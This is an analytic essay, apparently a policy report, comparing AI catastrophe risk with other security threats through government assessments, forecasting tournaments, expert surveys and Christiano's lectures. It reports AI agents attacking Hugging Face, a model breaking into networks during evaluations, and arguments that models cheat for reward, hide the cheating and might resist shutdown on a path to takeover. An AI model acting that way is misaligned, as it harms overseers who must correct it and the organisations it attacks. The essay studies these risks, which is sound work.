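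Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a manageable technical task, but they call defining the thresholds for an attack and signalling intentions "wicked" problems, which have no clear or final solution. They want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate. A vague threat may work better in some cases, because a rival who does not know the threshold may stay well below it. But vagueness also makes it easier for one side to cross the threshold by accident.

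### Escalation

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, distinguishes three ways to protect an AGI project from attack. A state can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology. The first two would undermine MAIM, because hardening or hiding facilities makes sabotage less likely to work and the threat of retaliation makes it riskier. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency, including about data centers. The superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable when they limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, but MAIM would require them to leave some of their most valuable commercial property exposed.

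Mueller also points out that states may carry out cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations secretly, which makes retaliation harder to threaten. Secrecy would help a saboteur escape punishment, but a threat of sabotage works only if the rival knows who is making it. A secret attack could also look like an accident or somebody else's work. The Robot Insurgency players offer some evidence of how a government might respond to an attack. They considered a Chinese cyberattack on American infrastructure an act of war and wanted to take military precautions around Taiwan. Their scenario involved deaths, so an attack that only damaged a training run might provoke a milder response. Hendrycks and colleagues would place data centers far from cities, partly to limit deaths from an attack.

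Their historical examples are better evidence that people have wanted preventive attacks than that states carry them out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. Israel did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could. Secret sabotage is more plausible and has a precedent in Stuxnet, though Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost.

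MAIM is therefore more plausible as a description of spying and minor sabotage than as a stable system that would prevent superintelligence. Its stability would depend on states judging each other's projects accurately, which the exercises suggest would be hard. It also depends on L, the harm that a rival's monopoly would do. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners, L is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues think, and states have less reason to risk sabotaging a rival's project. They would still have reason to fear a rival losing control of its AI, because the threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter an AI that has no cities to protect.

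Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, even if it is false. A government that wrongly thought a rival was months from a strategic monopoly might attack a data center, and the rival might respond with missiles. AI could then cause a major war even if superintelligence were impossible. Instability is the only one of RAND's five problems that could become a catastrophe without anyone building AGI.

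## What governments and intelligence agencies have said

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, told students at the National Defense University in October 2024 that AI would define the future (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He said the United States needed new capabilities, tools and doctrine to make AI serve American interests, and he announced the government's first strategy for using AI's power and managing its risks. He spoke of AI mainly as something to master in an age of competition between states, whereas the national security advisor Amodei later imagined treats it as a new power to fear.

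Governments also publish documents that list or rank threats. These differ in where they place AI and in the source of harm they describe: an AI acting on its own, people who misuse one, or a rival country that gets ahead.

### The American threat assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires, is the closest real equivalent to the report Amodei imagines. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), a group of 18 agencies and offices, published the latest edition in March. The agencies listed their top concerns for American territory as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. They did not include AI in this list, but discussed it in a chapter on technology, alongside quantum computing.

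In that chapter the agencies call AI a defining technology of the century. They describe China as the most capable competitor and say it aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. They note that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars and could help design weapons and carry out cyber operations. They write that humans must keep control of the machines and engineers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys such uses widely. So they recognise that AI itself could be dangerous, but they don't describe how control might fail or estimate how likely that is.

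The sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI, although Amodei fears it could be misused for both. The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups. The weapons section warns that synthetic biology and gene editing could produce new biological threats.

AI ranks low partly because of the assessment's purpose and timing. The assessment mainly covers the following year, and Amodei does not expect his "country of geniuses" before about 2027. The agencies used information available up to 14 March, before Mythos Preview first took over AISI's simulated company network in April. The assessment is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, and out of date on what AI can do to computer networks. It is better evidence that in early 2026 the agencies were more worried about synthetic opioids and foreign missiles able to reach the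 United States than about AI. Synthetic opioids had killed over 38,000 Americans in a year, and the agencies expect the number of missiles to grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035.

The order of the list also reflects politics. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the agencies had followed the priorities in President Trump's security strategy (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the assessment with earlier ones and finds AI far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025. But disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024, had almost disappeared from the assessment. AI was no worse at producing fake videos than before, and the Trump administration and its party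 had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation, so the omission probably reflects policy more than any decline in the threat.

Gabbard's spoken warning was stronger than the written one. She said humans must stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She also predicted that AI would speed up cyber threats, citing an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. This appears to be the campaign Anthropic described that month. If so, her example does not independently support Amodei's warnings, because the evidence came from his own company. Defense One reported that she blamed an operation run from China, but in her statement as delivered she mentioned only "cyber actors".

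Montgomery (2026), a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the agencies were right to treat AI as a "force multiplier" for America's enemies. He criticises them for hedging on more pressing matters, such as cyber operations already under way. If AI is only a multiplier, a list of enemies is a poor way to measure its danger, because any harm it adds will appear under China, Russia or organised crime, and AI itself will never top the list.

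### American strategy

Trump's officials write about AI mainly as a race to win. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) calls border security the primary element of national security. One of its five core interests abroad is that American technology and standards should lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

In June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI. In it he predicts that AI will be among the most transformative technologies for national security in American history. Amodei could agree with that, but Trump draws a different conclusion. He orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. He also directs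 the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The directive replaced the memorandum Sullivan had announced.

It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But its definition of an AI incident covers poor performance and lost or leaked data. The July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents fits this definition badly, because the agents did well at a task nobody wanted them to do.

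Trump treats AI companies as a possible danger. He orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. Amodei worries about a company using powerful AI to dominate everyone else, while Trump's order deals with a company that refuses to let the government use it. The two concerns conflict, because a company that can't switch off its own model also can't stop a government from misusing it.

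In August the White House (2026) again described the danger as coming from rivals, warning that potential adversaries were trying to steal American intellectual property, sensitive data and emerging technologies. Some in Congress wanted more attention to how AI systems themselves behave. A proposed amendment sent to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for war games similar to RAND's and for analysis of AI's autonomy and "strategic deception", as well as its cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities.

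### Britain

The British government keeps a National Risk Register, which scores possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, officials gave a pandemic the highest impact score and put its chance at 5–25% over five years. They classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens a country's economy, security or way of life. They gave chronic risks no scores, and in 2025 they moved them out of the register into a separate analysis. We therefore can't tell from the register whether the government thinks AI is more dangerous than a pandemic. The AI harms officials mentioned in 2023 were misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, which are very different from Amodei's scenarios.

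Britain's National Security Strategy of June 2025 focuses more on hostile states than on AI. Its starkest warning is that the country must prepare for a direct threat to its territory, possibly in wartime. It treats AI mainly as a technology in which Britain needs its own strengths.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, raised a concern closer to Amodei's fear of autonomous AI in his annual speech in October 2025. He said that MI5 had to consider future AI systems that might escape human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood plot and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm. Most of the speech was about terrorists and hostile states, so he presented AI as an additional concern, far from MI5's main one.

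Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) became more worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks between May 2025 and December 2026. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and effective over the next two years, but thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. By December 2026 its deputy technology chief thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because many companies have weak defences and an attack on one need not be advanced.

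### China

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI more explicitly than American officials have. In September 2024 a standards committee under China's internet regulator published an AI safety framework. One risk it listed was a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. In February 2025 the government's revised national emergency plan included AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought risks never encountered before, and called for systems to monitor it, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

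Beijing does not necessarily share Amodei's ranking. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Xi's doctrine of national security is founded on political security, which includes the Party's hold on power. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot that criticises the Party and an AI that copies itself onto other computers can therefore both count as safety problems, though the Party has much more experience with the first kind.

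China also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal it set in a 2017 national plan. Its warnings help it present itself as a responsible power and argue for international rules instead of American export controls, but they may still be sincere. Documents addressed to Chinese officials, such as the emergency plan, are better evidence of real concern than speeches to foreign audiences, although neither shows what the Chinese armed forces think.

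| Document or speech | Where AI appears | Main danger described |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | A chapter on technology, outside the list of top domestic concerns | China's progress and AI in warfare, with a brief warning about autonomy |
| White House strategy, November 2025 | One of three technologies within a core interest | Loss of American technological leadership |
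| White House memorandum, June 2026 | The main subject | Slow adoption, foreign AI and interference by suppliers |
| British risk register, 2023 | A chronic risk without a score | Misinformation and lost competitiveness |
| MI5 director's speech, October 2025 | A possible future risk | AI that escapes human control |
| Chinese safety framework, September 2024 | The main subject | Faulty systems, misuse and eventual loss of control |

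All three governments have at least accepted that AI could be catastrophic. In November 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of an international summit in Britain, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intentional or not. The United States signed under Biden, and Trump's officials have since given far more weight to staying ahead in AI.

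### "Digital nuclear weapons"

John Ratcliffe, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), ranked AI much higher than the threat assessment did. In a speech on 30 June 2026, he said it would not be "misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". According to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, he also said that tracking emerging technologies had been his highest priority since taking office, "right up there with China".

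Ratcliffe was apparently comparing AI's effect on the balance of power between states with that of the Manhattan Project and the Cold War arms race, not claiming that AI works like a nuclear weapon. This explanation comes from a Colombian report, Semana's *Director de la CIA lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la inteligencia artificial*. The Straits Times' report, from the news agency AFP, does not include it, so it is uncertain how much of it came from Ratcliffe himself.

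His other remarks support that reading. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to be fast and aggressive. An official might talk this way about a weapon that a rival is also building. American leaders in the 1940s, for example, wanted the atomic bomb because they thought it so dangerous. But an official would hardly talk this way about a technology he thought likely to cause accidents.

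Ratcliffe made the remark at a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business, which used the event to announce a billion-dollar credit programme for American intelligence agencies. He was also reorganising the CIA around cybersecurity. Less than three weeks earlier, the government had restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and AFP described his remark as a tacit defence of that policy. An agency that wants a larger role in controlling a technology has an interest in describing it as supremely important.

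His position also gives him access to secret tests and reports on foreign programmes, so he might know something that outsiders don't. But he published no test results or estimates to support the comparison. The comparison adds little to the evidence that people should take AI seriously, though it shows how seriously a senior official wanted them to take it.

### Warnings about hacking

In 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about frontier AI and cyber operations. Officials from all five countries have to agree on a joint warning, so it is less likely than a speech to reflect one person's enthusiasm. But the partners share a great deal of intelligence, so the warning does not amount to five separate findings. Because it concerns cyber operations, it is also more relevant to the misuse of AI than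 to an AI takeover.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos broke into nearly all classified American systems within hours. If an enemy had done this, it would have been among the worst intelligence disasters in American history. But other reports described the break-ins as controlled evaluations, and security experts doubted Warner's version.

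A controlled evaluation can differ from a real attack in ways that change what his claim means. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker must first find a way in. Testers may skip that step by starting the model inside the network, giving it an account or letting it attack a copy. They may also tell the security staff not to interfere. A success under those conditions would show that the systems were badly protected against an intruder who was already inside. This would be serious, because spies and careless employees do get inside, but it would not mean that anyone with access to Mythos could read American secrets from abroad.

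"Nearly all" is also hard to interpret. The government has a huge number of classified systems, from single computers to worldwide networks, and probably no one tested most of them in a few hours. The phrase might refer to nearly all the systems in one exercise. Breaking into nine of ten systems chosen for a test would fit Warner's words quite well, but the government's other systems would remain untested.

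A modest version of the claim is plausible. Mythos took over a simulated company network in some of AISI's tests, and government networks likely have some similar weaknesses. The literal version needs much stronger evidence, such as an account of what access the model started with and how the testers chose the systems. The government has good reason to keep those details secret, because they would help a real attacker.

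Warner's seat on the committee gives him access to classified briefings, so he may have seen evidence that the experts who doubt him have not. But classified assessments can be wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Many senators relied on that assessment when they voted to authorise war, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear program. Warner's access is a reason to listen to him, but it can't replace details that independent specialists could check.

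Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI in September 2026. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The 2026 invitation is good evidence that diplomats think AI matters for peace and security. But a briefing by two chief executives is not an assessment by the Council, and governments that rely on developers to explain the danger will tend to repeat the developers' views.

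### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but has also said it could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. On 4 October 2026, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate policy. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

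In his announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America in the lead and protecting its people's interests. It will deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, and how they could respond better, including with powers they already have. The review is sensible after the confusion in July over who had attacked Hugging Face.

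The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend a role for the federal government. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. If it compares the dangers and explains the reasoning, it could come closer than any earlier American document to the assessment Amodei imagines. Amodei considers biological attacks the worst form of misuse, but none of the four leaders runs an agency responsible for public health or nuclear security. They can ask other departments for help.

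Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, while being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them. His argument makes sense if the main danger is a foreign government with better AI. A country without the best models would also find it hard to study how they fail. But the leading country is likely to encounter new kinds of failure before anyone else, as OpenAI did in July, and a faster race leaves less time to correct them.

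Jay Clayton's appointment may also reflect a contest between agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. These agencies have relevant skills, particularly in cybersecurity and assessing foreign programmes. But people trained to look for foreign enemies may focus on the AI those enemies have and pay less attention to systems that fail on their own.

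A change of vocabulary will make US government documents harder to interpret. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, reports and other documents that are not laws. An official who writes about Super Intelligence may now mean a translation program instead of the superintelligence that researchers discuss. The term will also appear far more often in later reports, without a corresponding change in what the government believes.

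### Equal importance, different threats

Ratcliffe, Clayton and Amodei could all agree that powerful AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons and still disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. Similarly, three officials in 1945 could all have ranked the atomic bomb as the most important weapon in the world but wanted different policies, because one most feared a Soviet bomb, another an accidental explosion, and the third an American president with too much power.

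People who disagree only slightly about AI can reach opposite conclusions about whether to race ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing reduces the chance of a rival gaining a dangerous lead from 40% to 20%, but raises the chance of a disastrous loss of control from 5% to 10%. Racing then lowers one risk by 20 percentage points and raises the other by 5, so it is the safer policy unless losing control would be more than four times as bad as losing the race. Someone could easily think it is that much worse if they expect a rival's lead to make their country poorer and weaker but a loss of control to end self-government everywhere, though not if they expect a rival's victory to end self-government too.

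Those probabilities are as disputed as the harms. If racing adds 25 percentage points to the chance of losing control instead of 5, it is the more dangerous policy even when the two outcomes are equally bad. An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction will put that chance near zero and almost automatically reach Clayton's conclusion. Neither Clayton nor Ratcliffe has published such estimates, so it is impossible to tell whether they think the danger is small or think China's lead is worse.

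## Expert forecasts and surveys

Researchers and professional forecasters have published many probability estimates of the kind that officials keep private. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives also signed a less precise, one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of the top American AI companies, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

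The signatories did not have to agree on a probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign. The statement is good evidence that prominent people took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether they thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### A tournament on several catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, had already asked one group of 169 people about AI, nuclear weapons and disease in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made individual forecasts and then argued in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

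Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the two outcomes they considered. A catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median estimates:

| Cause, and who made the estimate | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
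| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI, specialists in AI | 12% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

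*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, even though both groups could win money by persuading others. The sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be very difficult, that humans would defend themselves, and that nobody would put an AI in charge of critical systems. Their opponents replied that people would do so because it would be efficient, and that an AI might act against humans to avoid being switched off.

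Superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed less about whether advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. In a later survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

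Both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing these risks. When FRI asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear risk. They apparently thought AI was more neglected than nuclear risk but not more dangerous.

### Checking the forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

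This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks than the less accurate ones.

The long-term forecasts will be almost impossible to check, because survival would be weak evidence for either one and extinction, though much stronger evidence, would leave nobody to assess it. Suppose we now consider the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally credible, and humanity survives to 2100. Survival was 97% likely on the first estimate and 99.62% likely on the second, so we should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

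The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader there pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI who is quoted in Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

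The wording of the question can matter even more. When FRI surveyed the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. People rarely think in fractions of a percent, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1%. An FRI employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the specialists had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

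### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, avoided some of these problems in October 2023 by surveying researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

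Other participants were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from all causes, so the more specific wording probably made the danger easier to imagine. Accurate reports of the survey can therefore give different medians. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives 5%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told TVW that AI Impacts had found a median of something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But participants could also have been thinking of a future in which humans are alive but powerless. Amodei fears that outcome too, so the survey fits his argument better than a survey about extinction alone would.

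Most of the invited researchers did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of epidemics, nuclear weapons or how governments behave in a crisis.

People who study a wider range of risks see AI as more of a long-term threat than a short-term one. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked over 1,300 specialists how severe 33 global risks would be. They ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, behind three environmental risks and misinformation. The rankings measure severity, so they don't show how likely the specialists thought an AI disaster was.

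Well-known individuals often give higher figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts it at 10–20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades at well above 50% if a race to build superintelligent robots is completely unfettered.

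Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods and different events, and Tegmark's depends on a condition. People who think AI is very dangerous are also more likely to work on AI safety, and journalists are more likely to quote them. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". He may be right, but anyone deciding whether to build or regulate something still has to act on a guess about its danger, even if they never put a number on it.

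### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano gave perhaps the most detailed recent warning in three lectures in Toronto, beginning on 9 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but in the lectures he spoke only for himself.

Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and even Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the American military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect roughly even odds of a takeover. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't go that fast, but he considers it exceptionally high even with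 realistic government policies. He says he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability.

His coin-flip estimate applies to the fastest and least careful path, and repeating it without that condition makes his forecast sound more extreme than it is. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Those figures are compatible with the coin flip because they have a time limit and allow for how he expects people to act.

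Paul Christiano's argument starts with how companies train AI. They reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to hide it better. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* describes his next step, in which the system comes to treat the restrictions as obstacles, and then the people who impose them. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed much of this path, but its agents did not see people as obstacles or try to take over completely. If AI systems did try to take over, he thinks they could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons development.

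The early part of this argument has the best evidence, since developers have caught real models cheating and hiding it. The step from cheating on a test to seeking power over humanity is much less certain. A system that seeks only a high score might go no further than tampering with the scoring program. Christiano could reply that people might switch off or correct such a system, so it has a reason to stop them. But nobody has yet observed a model follow that reasoning to an attempted takeover.

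His change of mind deserves some weight because, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But other specialists have become less worried. The safety researcher David Dalrymple explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026) why his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen to 5%. He hopes that well-aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of what is good and work together to defend them.

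### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that an unstoppable AI takeover is less likely than an asteroid disaster. He told TVW that the biggest danger is a few people gaining central control of AI, because AI will shape all the information people receive. This is close to Amodei's fear of a seizure of power, so LeCun could think AI threatens democracy even if he rejects the prospect of rogue AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised language models as unreliable, but he argued in 2023 that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious harm.

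GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* accepts that AI could help criminals and hostile states cause deadly crises, but calls the argument for human extinction vague. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, offered little detail beyond a new virus and a hacking spree. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that chimpanzees couldn't list all the ways humans might wipe them out either. His comparison explains why a vague warning could still be true, but it would excuse almost any vague warning. Russell thinks people misusing AI are the greater risk for the next year or two.

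Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, named after researchers' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, recommends examining each route to disaster and the assumptions behind it, because supposedly new risks usually resemble old ones. RAND's researchers took this approach when they studied extinction, and their leader wrote in Scientific American (2025) that they had doubted such probability forecasts were useful for policymaking. Their method shows a government what to protect, which a single percentage can't do, but the government still needs rough probabilities to decide which route to deal with first.

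The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that experts are far from a consensus that AI will cause extinction, and that poor oversight and engineering explain much of the recent trouble with AI agents. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the danger of superintelligence a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. Companies preparing to sell shares may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't explain why academics with nothing to sell are worried. The lack of consensus on extinction also doesn't mean that experts agree AI won't cause it.

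Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a more moderate view, recommending that most time and effort go to more urgent risks while we learn to understand the existential one. People who disagree about AI's future mostly accept that present systems can't take over. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that these systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

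### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of the date also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

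In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and specialists gave it 9%. Both groups underestimated the progress that followed, and more recent forecasts often predict a much earlier arrival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of that and that the danger came from the people who control the technology.

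Christiano's forecasts show how quickly a specialist's view can change. In a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel summarised Christiano's expectations for very advanced AI as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's later summary that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

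If forecasters keep moving their predicted dates earlier, even their most recent predictions may be too late. But people can also overreact to a few months of exciting developments, and the most confident forecasters tend to be those closest to those developments.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the very early dates assume recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop Amodei describes in which AI helps to build its successors. Such a loop would matter for national security because a country a few months behind could fall further behind, and everyone would have less time to notice that something was going wrong.

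BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI helped produce more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning research. He also cites a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and by his account they now do about 40%. He put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50% in September and about two-thirds by November, though he had low confidence in the data.

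Neither example directly measures AI research. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas a machine learning researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. Waiting for training runs also limits the benefit of faster thinking, although companies are spending heavily on more computers.

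The best evidence is private. According to Infobae, Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. An outside review is more convincing than a company's own announcement, but other researchers can't check this one until it is published. In the interview, Patel asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Customers may take time to adopt new systems, or the measured progress may be greater than the useful progress.

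AI is probably speeding up some parts of AI research, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that this has started a self-reinforcing process. An advisor would learn more from a regular, independently checked record of how long AI companies take to make comparable improvements than from another survey.

### When an unlikely disaster outweighs a likelier one

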